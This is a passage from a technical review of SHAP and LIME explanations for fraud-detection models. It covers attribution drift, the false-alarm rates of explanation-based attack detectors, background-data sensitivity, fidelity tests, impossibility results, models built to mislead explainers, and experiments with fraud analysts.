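SHAP attributions can also change without an attack. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) measured how much a boosted-tree model's SHAP profile changed from month to month on the simulated Sparkov card payments. The profile is each feature's average share of the total attribution. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between consecutive months' profiles, which is 0 when they are identical and increases the more they differ.

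| Payments explained | Same model throughout | Model retrained every month |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| Frauds | 0.057 | 0.074 |

An alarm for attacks would have to ignore movements of this size. Retraining alone tripled the movement for all payments, so a bank that retrains often would need a new baseline each time. When the model stayed the same, the profile of frauds moved almost five times as much as the profile of all payments. Part of that gap is probably noise, because some months had only 258 frauds and Wu found that smaller samples give larger distances.

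All three groups are poor places to look for a few successful attacks. Wu explained up to 2,000 payments a month. If 100 payments in 10 million are attacks, a random sample of 2,000 has about a 2% chance of containing even one. Successful evasions are designed to score low, so they tend not to be among the highest-scoring payments. A bank can identify the frauds only after customers have reported them. Monthly profiles might reveal a large campaign but can't identify an individual disguised payment.

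A change in the SHAP profile doesn't necessarily mean that the detector is performing worse. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) notes that a fraud detector's explanations can change without any loss in detection, and recommends measuring the two separately.

### The framework tested on Gulf bank data

In *Robust AI for Financial Fraud Detection in the GCC*, Al-Daoud and Abu-AlSondos (2025) tested a framework that includes SHAP and LIME on real transactions from banks in the Gulf Cooperation Council, covering 2020 to 2024. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 35% to 5%.

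The explanations almost certainly didn't cause the fall. In this framework, SHAP and LIME help human experts review decisions the model has already made, and no part of the system searches the SHAP values for signs of an attack. The paper attributes the fall to adversarial training and FraudGAN, which generates artificial frauds to train the model. The experts' reviews can lead to retraining, so the explanations could have helped indirectly, but the researchers didn't test the framework with and without the explanations. They planned to measure how stable the explanations were and how often experts agreed with them, but the paper reports neither.

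It also isn't clear that adversarial training accounts for all of the improvement. The researchers compared the complete framework with a baseline and didn't add the parts one at a time. The framework also handles the rarity of fraud better, using artificial examples and heavier penalties for missed frauds. Those changes alone raised recall on ordinary frauds from 35% to 85%, and a model that catches far more fraud will usually catch more disguised fraud too.

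The figures are also hard to reconcile. The baseline had a recall of 35%, so it missed 65% of ordinary frauds, yet it missed only 35% of the disguised ones. The full framework missed 15% of ordinary frauds and 5% of disguised ones. If these figures are comparable, disguising a fraud made it easier to catch, which would be strange. The researchers may have used a different baseline for the attacks, or disguised only frauds that the model had already flagged, but the paper doesn't say so. It also omits the number of attacks and the size of the changes. The 5% is therefore weak evidence for the framework as a whole and no evidence for detecting attacks from explanations.

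### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a bank runs a SHAP-based detector on 10 million card payments, of which 100 are attacks. At the European fraud rate, these payments would include about 1,400 frauds, so the example assumes that roughly one in fourteen of them is disguised in a way the detector could notice.

A detector with 95% recall catches 95 of the attacks. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900 payments, which is 99,999. The share of alarms that are correct is

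95 / (95 + 99,999) = 0.00095

or about one in 1,050. The next table repeats the calculation for other false-alarm rates, keeping recall at 95%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.45% | 45,000 | 1 in 475 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

Fidel and colleagues mention the 5% rate, and Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.45% rate. More than 99% of the alarms from Sharma and colleagues' detector were correct on their balanced test data, but more than 99% of its alarms on these payments would be false.

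A bank couldn't check 100,000 alarms by hand. The Fraud Detection Handbook's figure implies that a review team could check about 10,000, and ordinary fraud alerts already take up that time. Automatically declining every flagged payment would stop 95 attacks but block 100,000 legitimate purchases, ten times the false-decline rate Stripe reports for Radar.

For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one legitimate payment in 105,000. A small test can't establish a rate that low. If a detector raised no false alarms on 10,000 legitimate payments, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would raise 3,000 false alarms in 10 million payments, and only one alarm in 33 would be correct.

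A larger share of alarms is correct when attacks are more common. If 10,000 of the 10 million payments were attacks, the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would be right about once in 12 alarms. A bank might accept that during a surge like the one Tan and colleagues describe, particularly if it asked the buyer for an extra authentication step instead of declining the payment. The detector could stay off, or only record its results, the rest of the time, but the bank would need another way to notice that a surge had begun.

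### Explaining the payments that passed

Many banks would naturally compute SHAP values only for the payments that the model flags, since those are the ones analysts review. A SHAP-based detector would then miss successful evasions, because they get low scores and raise no alert.

At the rates Mestre and colleagues report, a fraud model flags about 9,350 of every 10 million payments. To look for attacks that evaded the model, the bank must also explain the model's decisions on the other 9.99 million, more than a thousand times as many. Whether that is practical depends on the model and the explanation method. Wu describes the SHAP audit as the resource-intensive part of the system and runs it once a month on a sample.

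The bank could save money by explaining only a random sample of approved payments, but it would miss most attacks. A 1% sample would include, on average, one of the 100 attacks.

A bank could use SHAP to explain only the payments that scored just below the fraud threshold. Some attacks would fall in this group, because DeepFool stops as soon as the decision flips, and FRAUD-RLA gets the same reward for a payment that barely passes as for one with a very low score. But an attacker with a good copy of the model can leave a safety margin, as the Milan attackers did when they filtered their thefts through a strict copy. The group would also include many honest but unusual purchases, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

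The bank has more flexibility over when it explains a payment than over what the explanation costs. It could approve the payment first and explain it a few minutes later, often in time to block the card before the next purchase. A late alarm is much less useful for a large transfer that the recipient can withdraw at once.

Unreported evasions can poison the detector as well as the fraud model. A detector trained on the bank's own records learns the SHAP pattern of earlier successful attacks as normal behaviour, so repeated attacks of the same kind become harder to notice. The bank can reduce the problem by training only on payments old enough that customers have had time to report fraud. The detector's training data is then weeks out of date, and if the bank has retrained the fraud model in the meantime, it has to recompute the SHAP values for those payments with the new model.

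## How accurate, stable and fast SHAP and LIME are on fraud models

Any errors in SHAP values carry over to the detectors and auditors that rely on them. The size of those errors depends largely on the fraud model. For boosted trees, a shortcut computes SHAP values exactly, and in one payment system it took 18.5 milliseconds. For most other models, SHAP programs have to sample, and two runs on the same record can give completely different main reasons for the same decision. LIME samples for every model. Even with exact SHAP values, an auditor may not know how the score would change if a feature changed.

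### Testing fidelity by removing features

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a score from 250 trees, so researchers test fidelity indirectly. They measure comprehensiveness by replacing the explanation's top-ranked features with neutral values and recording how far the score falls. They can also measure sufficiency by keeping only the top features and checking how much of the model's performance remains.

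Suppose a payment has a fraud score of 0.62, and SHAP ranks the device and the merchant as the two most important features. If replacing both with typical values lowers the score to 0.10, the explanation's comprehensiveness is the size of that drop, 0.52. The drop is hard to interpret without a comparison, because replacing two random features might lower the score by 0.05 or by 0.50.

The result also depends on the replacement values, because they may produce a record that could never occur. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), removing SHAP's top three features gave a fidelity score of 0.620 for an XGBoost model, and removing 82 gave the same score. With LIME's ranking, the scores were 0.622 and 0.620. If removing three features gives about the same score as removing 82, the test can't distinguish a good ranking from a bad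 one.

In the same study, the neural network's fidelity score was 0.839 without SHAP's top three features and 0.984 without LIME's. The score appears to fall as predictions change more, so lower is better here, which suggests that SHAP found the more influential features.

### One payment, two backgrounds

SHAP values depend on replacement values too, which come from the background payments. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, define the score when the model knows only the features in a set S as

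v(S) = average of f(x_S, z) over the background payments

where x_S is the payment's own values for the features in S, and z supplies the rest.

The two-feature model from the earlier SHAP example gives payments from a familiar device a score of 0.02 if they are small and 0.10 if they are large. Payments from a new device score 0.06 if small and 0.40 if large. The payment to explain is large and from a new device. Background A contains two small payments, and background B contains one small and one large. All four payments are from familiar devices.

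| | Background A | Background B |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither feature) | 0.02 | (0.02 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.06 |
| v(amount) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| v(device) | 0.06 | (0.06 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.23 |
| v(both) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| SHAP value of the amount | (0.08 + 0.34) / 2 = 0.21 | (0.04 + 0.17) / 2 = 0.105 |
| SHAP value of the device | (0.30 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.17 | (0.30 + 0.17) / 2 = 0.235 |

The amount is the main reason when the payment is compared with background A, and the device is the main reason when it is compared with background B. Neither answer is a mistake, because a large amount is less unusual when half of the background payments are large.

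*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the background data to fit the question. A bank should use genuine payments as the background to learn why a payment scored higher than ordinary genuine ones, and the cardholder's other purchases to learn why it scored higher than those. An explanation in an audit file is hard to interpret unless the file also records the background.

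### How much explanations vary between runs

Hwang and colleagues measured how often this matters. They used four datasets, two on credit risk and none on fraud, and explained each prediction five times, each time with a new random background of 100 records. They compared the runs partly by Jaccard distance, which is 0 when two lists of top features have the same members and 1 when they share none. Two top-three lists that share two features contain four different features, so their distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

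In one case, a neural network rejected a loan application with high confidence, and two explanations of that decision listed different main reasons. The first listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. The second listed savings, the current account and credit history.

This kind of disagreement appeared across the datasets and models, including on high-confidence predictions. On the larger datasets, changing the background usually altered the explanations more than retraining the model did. Some of the variation may come from the random choice of feature sets to evaluate, which the experiment didn't fully control.

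*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that SHAP became more stable as the background dataset grew, but computing time rises in proportion, so 1,000 records take about ten times as long as 100. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, replacing the background with a few cluster averages also made the results more consistent between runs, but they could still be inaccurate, far from those obtained with the full training data.

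Boosted trees largely avoid the problem because TreeSHAP can explain them without sampling feature sets. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) describes TreeSHAP as close to a default choice for XGBoost fraud models. One version also takes its averages from the training counts stored in the trees, so it needs no separate background data. Repeating the calculation on the same model and payment gives the same answer. The paper also warns that correlated features can distort Shapley values. Such features are common in payment data, for example a card's spending over one day and over seven days.

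SHAP forces its values to add up to the score, so a correct sum is not evidence of stability. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the sums were correct to within 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in all 3,240 explanations.

LIME has no such guarantee, and its local model often fits poorly. The same study measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the fraud model's outputs around a record that LIME's weighted sum reproduces. The median R² was 0.545, and a fifth of the explanations had an R² below 0.5.

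LIME was also less stable than SHAP in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), which tested models of customer churn, credit risk and staff turnover. On all three datasets, LIME's explanations were less stable for XGBoost than for random forests. This matters for banks because many of them use boosted trees such as XGBoost.

### SHAP and LIME on three fraud datasets

De Lima and Pisani (2026) made the most direct comparison on card fraud in *Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques*. They trained five kinds of model on the Kaggle card data, on 19 features of the IEEE-CIS payments, and on simulated card payments with 12 features. They ran five-fold cross-validation with five random seeds and explained one fraud in each of the 25 runs. They scored each explanation by counting how many of its top ten features also had one of the ten largest weights in a logistic regression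 trained on the same data.

| Data and method | Decision tree | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | Ten features picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, SHAP | 56% | 71% | 74% | 52% | 64% | 33% |
| Kaggle, LIME | 55% | 67% | 66% | 54% | 66% | 33% |
| IEEE-CIS, SHAP | 39% | 66% | 65% | 49% | 40% | 53% |
| IEEE-CIS, LIME | 45% | 58% | 59% | 40% | 43% | 53% |
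| Simulated, SHAP | 84% | 87% | 87% | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| Simulated, LIME | 82% | 82% | 81% | 82% | 82% | 83% |

SHAP did better than LIME in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and de Lima and Pisani conclude that it gives better results. That conclusion is weak, as the last column, which isn't in the paper, shows. Any two sets of ten features chosen from 12 share at least eight, so scores on the simulated data could only fall between 80% and 100%, and a random choice would average 83%. SHAP's five wins there are therefore very little evidence that it is better. On the IEEE-CIS data, both methods scored below the random level for the decision tree, the neural network and the random forest.

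Low scores don't prove that the explanations were wrong, because a neural network may rely on different features than a logistic regression does. Even for the logistic regression, a feature with a large weight gets a SHAP value near zero if the payment's value for that feature is average.

In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to OpenXAI. This benchmark treats regression coefficients as the correct explanation for every record, so it gives the best marks to methods whose explanations never change. A fairer test on fraud data would replace each method's top features, measure how much the model's score changes, and compare that with the change from replacing randomly chosen features.

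### How oversampling distorts SHAP

Many researchers add artificial frauds to their data with SMOTE. Doing this before separating the training data from the test data causes two problems.

Applying SMOTE before splitting the data into training and test sets causes leakage. SMOTE may create an artificial fraud halfway between two real ones, A and B. If A then goes into the test set and the artificial fraud into the training set, the model trains on a near-copy of a payment it is later tested on. This makes the model seem more accurate than it is, and tests of its explanations partly measure how well it has memorized those copies. Some artificial frauds also end up in the test set, so some of the payments that researchers explain are not real.

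The second problem is that if half of the background payments are frauds, SHAP compares each payment with a population in which fraud is common. Suppose a logistic regression gives the merchant's recent fraud rate a weight of 10, and the rate averages 0.01 for genuine payments and 0.30 for frauds. The table gives the rate's SHAP value, in log-odds, for a payment to a merchant with a rate of 0.10, ten times the genuine average.

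| Background | Average merchant fraud rate | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| One fraud in 1,000 | 0.0103 | 10 × (0.10 − 0.0103) = +0.90 |
| Half frauds, after oversampling | 0.155 | 10 × (0.10 − 0.155) = −0.55 |

The model's weights are the same in both rows, but with the oversampled background, an analyst would conclude from the explanation that the shop's bad record made the payment look safer.

Splitting the data before oversampling prevents the leakage but doesn't fix SHAP's background data. De Lima and Pisani, for example, probably split first, since their precision figures imply that the test data kept the natural fraud rate, but they used the oversampled training data as the background. A bank can avoid this by drawing the background from the original payments, even if it trains the model on oversampled ones.

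### When two models' explanations agree

Some researchers use SHAP values to improve the fraud score itself. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, combined XGBoost with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. For each payment, the system weighted each model based on how well the two models' SHAP rankings agreed.

The idea failed a stricter test in *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (Uddin, 2026), which repeated the work on all 590,540 IEEE-CIS payments and withdrew the earlier results for the combined system. The first study split the payments at random, while the second trained on the earliest 60%, tuned on the next 20% and tested once on the last 20%. The second study also computed each payment's history only from earlier payments and used no oversampling.

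The combined system reached a PR-AUC of 0.5045, compared with 0.5025 for XGBoost alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0027 to +0.0074, so the true effect could be zero. Giving the LSTM a fixed 15% weight for every payment worked about as well, so agreement between explanations seems to have added nothing useful to the two fraud scores.

The two studies also differ on which models' explanations are stable. Uddin and Aziz ranked the features on 30 random samples of 200 payments and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings match. XGBoost scored 0.99 and the LSTM 0.50, and Uddin and Aziz declared XGBoost's explanations suitable for regulatory documents. In the later study, the LSTM had the most consistent explanations of the four model types tested.

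The first study measured stability across different payments, while the second measured it across retrained models. The second also used a different SHAP program for the LSTM. A bank that retrains every month needs to know how stable the explanations are after retraining, which the first study's W of 0.99 doesn't measure.

The choice of SHAP program can greatly change the feature rankings. When Uddin and Aziz explained the same LSTM with two programs, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.49.

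Their fidelity figures may also be unreliable. They call the LSTM's sufficiency of 0.4949 close to chance, but XGBoost's was 0.5000. Removing ten features from the LSTM also had a much smaller effect (0.067) than removing five (0.553), which suggests a problem with the test. In the later study, XGBoost's explanations had the highest comprehensiveness on frauds.

### How long an explanation takes

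*Who Audits the Auditor?* (Wang, 2026) describes a prototype for approving company payments. A boosted-tree model took 1.2 milliseconds to score a payment, and SHAP took another 18.5 milliseconds to find the top five features, about four-fifths of the 23.4 milliseconds for the whole request. Wang tested the system on the Kaggle card data and on 10,000 synthetic payments, but does not report times for the slowest requests, which matter most when a decision has a deadline.

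A delay of that size fits easily into the 200 milliseconds that the bank described by Mestre and colleagues allows, but it would use more than a third of the 50 milliseconds that Mastercard gives for refining its risk score. Over the bank's 4.2 million payments a day, it would add up to nearly 22 hours of computing, enough to keep one processor running almost all day.

The general-purpose version of SHAP is much slower. In one of Hwang and colleagues' runs, it took about 24 hours on a graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions, or 9.6 seconds each. At that speed, the bank would need about 470 such processors to explain every payment.

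Studies disagree about whether LIME is faster than SHAP. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says LIME takes more computation than model-specific SHAP programs such as TreeSHAP. De Lima and Pisani found LIME faster in nine of their 15 comparisons, not counting a one-time setup of two to four seconds. Rawal and colleagues found it faster in some cases and slower in others. The table gives seconds per explanation, calculated from their totals for the last three rows.

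| Model explained | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random forests, de Lima and Pisani | 0.49–1.72 | 0.10–0.41 |
| Their other four models | 0.01–0.11 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Random forest on product data, Rawal and colleagues | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| Logistic regression on criminal records | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Logistic regression on credit data | 0.29 | 1.34 |

LIME was several times faster than SHAP on random forests but was not consistently faster elsewhere. Rawal and colleagues estimated LIME's times in the last two rows from shorter runs. None of these rows covers boosted trees, so a bank should time both methods on its own model and hardware.

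Mestre and colleagues compare five types of explanation for the bank's XGBoost model: SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals (the smallest change that would reverse the decision), rules extracted from a simple decision tree that imitates the model, and prototypes (similar past payments). The ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Family | Fidelity rating | Typical time | Proposed use at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | Under 50 ms | Every payment |
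| LIME | 4 | About 80 ms | None |
| Counterfactuals | 4 | About 100 ms | Disputes and analyst reviews |
| Extracted rules | 4 | Too slow for live use | Weekly compliance reports |
| Prototypes | 3 | About 60 ms | None |

The times are typical values for each method, not measurements from the bank. The ranking is also sensitive to the researchers' ratings. SHAP comes first because they multiply each method's overall usefulness by its efficiency rating, which is 4 for SHAP and 3 for counterfactuals. If SHAP's rating were also 3, the two would tie.

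### What SHAP values can't establish

If the amount of a payment has a SHAP value of +0.20, that value alone may not help an auditor at all in working out whether a slightly smaller amount would get a lower fraud score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024).

Two models that use only the payment amount could both give a €100 payment a score of 0.30 and the background payments, of €10 and €500, an average score of 0.10. The SHAP value of the amount would then be 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20 in both models, even if the score at €90 fell to 0.25 in one and rose to 0.35 in the other. An auditor couldn't tell from the SHAP value which model was in use, because that value depends only on the scores at €10, €100 and €500.

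The theorem generalises this example to attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average background score. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, but LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

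The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that some background records lie outside the range the auditor is asking about. The type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any way inside that range and be piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, any rule for inferring the model's behaviour near the record from the attribution satisfies

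specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

For a rule that uses SHAP values to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour, sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour in models that have it, and specificity is the worst-case chance of ruling it out in models that don't. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on SHAP values can guarantee a better combination. SHAP values alone therefore can't establish whether a higher transaction amount raises the fraud score, or whether the model ignores a feature whose SHAP value is near zero.

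The guarantee fails when it has to cover all possible models, so SHAP may still do better on the models that banks train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five small tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data. One dataset covered credit approval, but none covered payments.

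The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where an auditor can read the answer from the sign of the weight. As stated, it doesn't cover boosted trees either, because their scores change in steps rather than along straight lines. But trees can easily reproduce the two models in the example, so a bank can't rely on them to avoid the problem.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that single-feature attributions fail even on very simple models if some features are correlated, and proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead. For a fraud model, one group might be all the figures on a card's recent spending.

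Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to decide exactly what the question is and then run the model on altered records. To find out whether the score responds to a feature, a tester tries n random values within a distance δ of the current one and checks whether any of them changes the score by more than ε. If the score can't change faster than a known rate L, the test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real response is at least

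1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, the bracketed term is 0.6, so five evaluations give a 92% chance. Testing ten features jointly takes about 20,000 evaluations for a chance of over 90%. Wang's model scored 45,000 payments a second in batches, so 20,000 evaluations would take less than half a second.

The formula doesn't hold for boosted trees because their scores can jump, but a tester can still test a single feature exactly. The score changes only at the cut-offs in the trees, so the tester can try one value between each pair of neighbouring cut-offs for that feature. The bank model with 250 trees has at most 15,750 cut-offs over all its features. If the feature is the payment amount, the tester also has to recompute any averages that include the current payment.

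### Explainers that a model's builder has misled

A model's builder can make standard explainers misreport which features the model relies on, which could mislead a bank that uses SHAP or LIME to check a fraud model bought from a vendor. Two recent studies tested possible defences on models whose true main feature the researchers knew, but they used credit and crime data, not fraud data.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. On a dataset of criminal records, the combination's accuracy stayed above 0.8 over a wider range of test models than either method's alone, then declined gradually. The researchers acknowledge that the test models targeted LIME or SHAP separately, so the combination has not been tested on a model designed to target it. Multiplying also loses information, because two negative values give a positive product,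 just as two positive values do.

Rawal and colleagues' method, Rule of Thumb, fits a sum of per-feature functions to predict decisions the model has already made, without running the model on altered records. It hides features at random during fitting so that the sum still gives a reasonable estimate when some are missing. The next table shows how often each method ranked the true feature first in five tests of LIME and five of SHAP.

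| Data | LIME | SHAP | Rule of Thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Criminal records, first test | 0% | 1.9% | 100% |
| Criminal records, second test | 0.3% | 35.0% | 100% |
| Crime rates, first test | 0% | 4.0% | 89.5–90.5% |
| Crime rates, second test | 0% | 1.0% | 90.0–91.0% |

Rule of Thumb is also fast. It took about a second to fit on average, after which each explanation was almost instant.

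These results show that LIME and SHAP can fail almost completely when a model's builder designs it to mislead them. They are weaker evidence that Rule of Thumb is safe, since the test models targeted LIME and SHAP and no adaptive attacker tried to mislead Rule of Thumb. Unlike LIME and SHAP, Rule of Thumb looks for features that predict the model's decisions, which may include some that the model never uses. If stolen cards usually appear on new devices, the device could rank highly for a model that uses only the card's spending.

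An auditor without access to a vendor's model might train a copy of it and explain the copy. Rawal and colleagues found that such explanations can mislead even if nobody intends them to. They trained two random forests to imitate Amazon's product rankings, and both were 69% accurate. By the forests' built-in importance measure, a column of random noise accounted for 1% of total importance in one and 23% in the other. The SHAP explanations of the two copies also differed, so an auditor's findings would have depended on which copy they trained.

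## Whether explanations help fraud analysts

Analysts who review flagged payments also see SHAP and LIME explanations. An explanation can match the model closely without helping an analyst who has about a minute to decide. Two experiments, published in 2021 and 2022, tested whether explanations helped the same three professional analysts. Explanations did not significantly improve decisions in either experiment compared with showing the fraud score alone, and they slowed the analysts down in the second. In a larger experiment from 2026, members of the public who read explanations by a language model followed its predictions more often, including the wrong ones, and were no more accurate. No published study appears to have given fraud analysts payments that an attacker had disguised.

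### About a minute for each payment

The online merchant in both experiments uses a random forest that scores payments from 0 to 1,000. The merchant automatically approves payments that score under 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those over 617 (3.2%). Analysts review those in between, plus some that handwritten rules flag. For each payment, the analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the device, the location of the IP address, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer.

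These are the payments the model is least sure about, so the score alone gives the analyst little help in telling them apart.

Companies that sell fraud detection say that explanations help analysts work faster and better. Morris, in *AI is flagging fraud. Can you explain why?*, writes that explainable detection shortens investigations and reduces alert fatigue. Morris is a product director at one such company, Cleafy, and gives no data. The explanations Morris describes are specific signals that an investigator can verify, such as malware on the customer's device, rather than SHAP values. If the claim is right, explanations could save analysts a lot of time. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an industry estimate that false alarms take up about 27% of financial crime teams' working hours.

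### The first experiment with professional analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) selected 1,300 payments from the merchant's review range so that about half were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data and the score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

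Each explanation listed the six features, out of 111, with the largest contributions to the score. Features that raised the score were in red and those that lowered it were in green. The contributions were calculated with SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a payment down each decision tree and credits each feature with the change in predicted risk at every test that uses it.

| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Recall | Genuine payments declined | Average time |
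|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

The researchers counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, a looser standard than the usual 5%. They used chi-squared tests for accuracy and rank-based tests for time, and corrected for multiple comparisons. Showing analysts the score reduced their average time by a quarter (p < 0.01) but lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points (p = 0.08).

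Accuracy was higher with each kind of explanation than with the score alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Accuracy was 8.7 points higher with SHAP, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 18, so SHAP could have made no difference or helped a lot.

Part of the drop in accuracy when analysts saw the score comes from a difference in the share of frauds between the two stages. The published percentages are consistent with 92 frauds among 200 payments in the first stage and 104 among 196 in the second. The analysts approved most payments, so having more frauds in the sample lowered their accuracy. Weighting frauds and genuine payments equally reduces the drop from 11 points to about 7, which could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

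The analysts were least likely to agree that LIME helped them decide faster. Its explanations were repetitive, with one feature appearing in about 90% of them. The researchers also measured how often the analysts agreed with each other, but the percentages suggest that only 10 to 13 payments in each condition went to all three analysts, which is too few to support a conclusion.

### A second experiment, closer to the real job

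Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same merchant, model and analysts but with payments the analysts hadn't seen. They used 500 payments in each condition and kept the fraud rate at 15%, its natural level for reviewed payments. Analysts could now escalate a payment. Two new conditions showed fake explanations, one listing features at random and the other listing irrelevant facts such as the second at which the payment took place.

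The researchers also replaced accuracy as the main measure with the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, which they call percent dollar regret. With their cost assumptions, it is

regret = (0.8 × D + 3 × F) / (4 × G)

where D is the total value of the genuine payments the analysts declined, F is the value of the frauds they approved, and G is the value of all the genuine payments. A genuine sale counts four times because the merchant expects the customer to spend three times as much again in future. Declining it has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing that future business, so the cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value. An approved fraud costs three times its value, to allow for the lost goods, fees, penalties and further fraud it might attract.

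Suppose an analyst reviews 20 payments of $100, of which 17 are genuine, and the possible revenue is $6,800. A single mistake of either kind leaves accuracy at 95%, but declining one genuine payment costs $80, a regret of 1.2%, while approving one fraud costs $300, a regret of 4.4%.

The reported times include a penalty of ten minutes for each escalated payment. The last column, which isn't in the paper, removes it.

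| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Recall | Escalated | Average time | Time without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 44 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 38 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 48 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 42 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 49 s |
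| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 49 s |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 53 s |

Showing analysts the model's score made them faster and more accurate. Adding SHAP or TreeInterpreter explanations made them significantly slower and improved no measure of their decisions, and real explanations did no better than fake ones. Regret did not differ significantly between any two conditions, even when the researchers varied the cost assumptions.

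A drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds the score saved. A rise in escalations also accounts for about 6 of the 16 seconds that SHAP added, although that rise was not significant. Both effects would therefore be smaller for a merchant whose senior analysts need less than ten minutes per case.

The analysts felt more confident with explanations. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. LIME also had the highest regret, though the difference could be due to chance. A bank that judges an explanation tool by asking analysts whether they like it could easily choose one that doesn't help.

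In interviews, one analyst said they worked faster by ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another checked each explanation against the data. The analysts wanted to know how reliable earlier explanations had been, and one asked for all the important facts on a single screen.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Neither the 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues nor the later one by Amarasinghe and colleagues shows that explanations improve on the model's score. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 study as finding a significant rise in accuracy from explanations, and present their own result as drastically different, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the rise was not significant. The two studies conflict over the score itself, which was associated with lower accuracy in the first experiment and higher accuracy in the second.

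The fraud rate in the sample strongly affects accuracy. The next table shows what the error rates from the first experiment would mean at each fraud rate, assuming that the analysts behaved the same way and that frauds and genuine payments had the same average value.

| First experiment | Accuracy at 50% fraud | Accuracy at 15% fraud | Regret at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 60.1% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
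| Data and score | 52.7% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| With SHAP | 59.5% | 79.5% | 11.5% |
| With LIME | 58.5% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| Approving every payment | 50.0% | 85.0% | 13.2% |

The first study's main result was that analysts were most accurate with the data alone. If the fraud rate were 15% and their error rates stayed the same, they would be more accurate with SHAP or LIME. At that rate, though, approving every payment would be more accurate than the analysts in every condition of both experiments. Measured by regret, the data alone, SHAP and LIME are almost equal.

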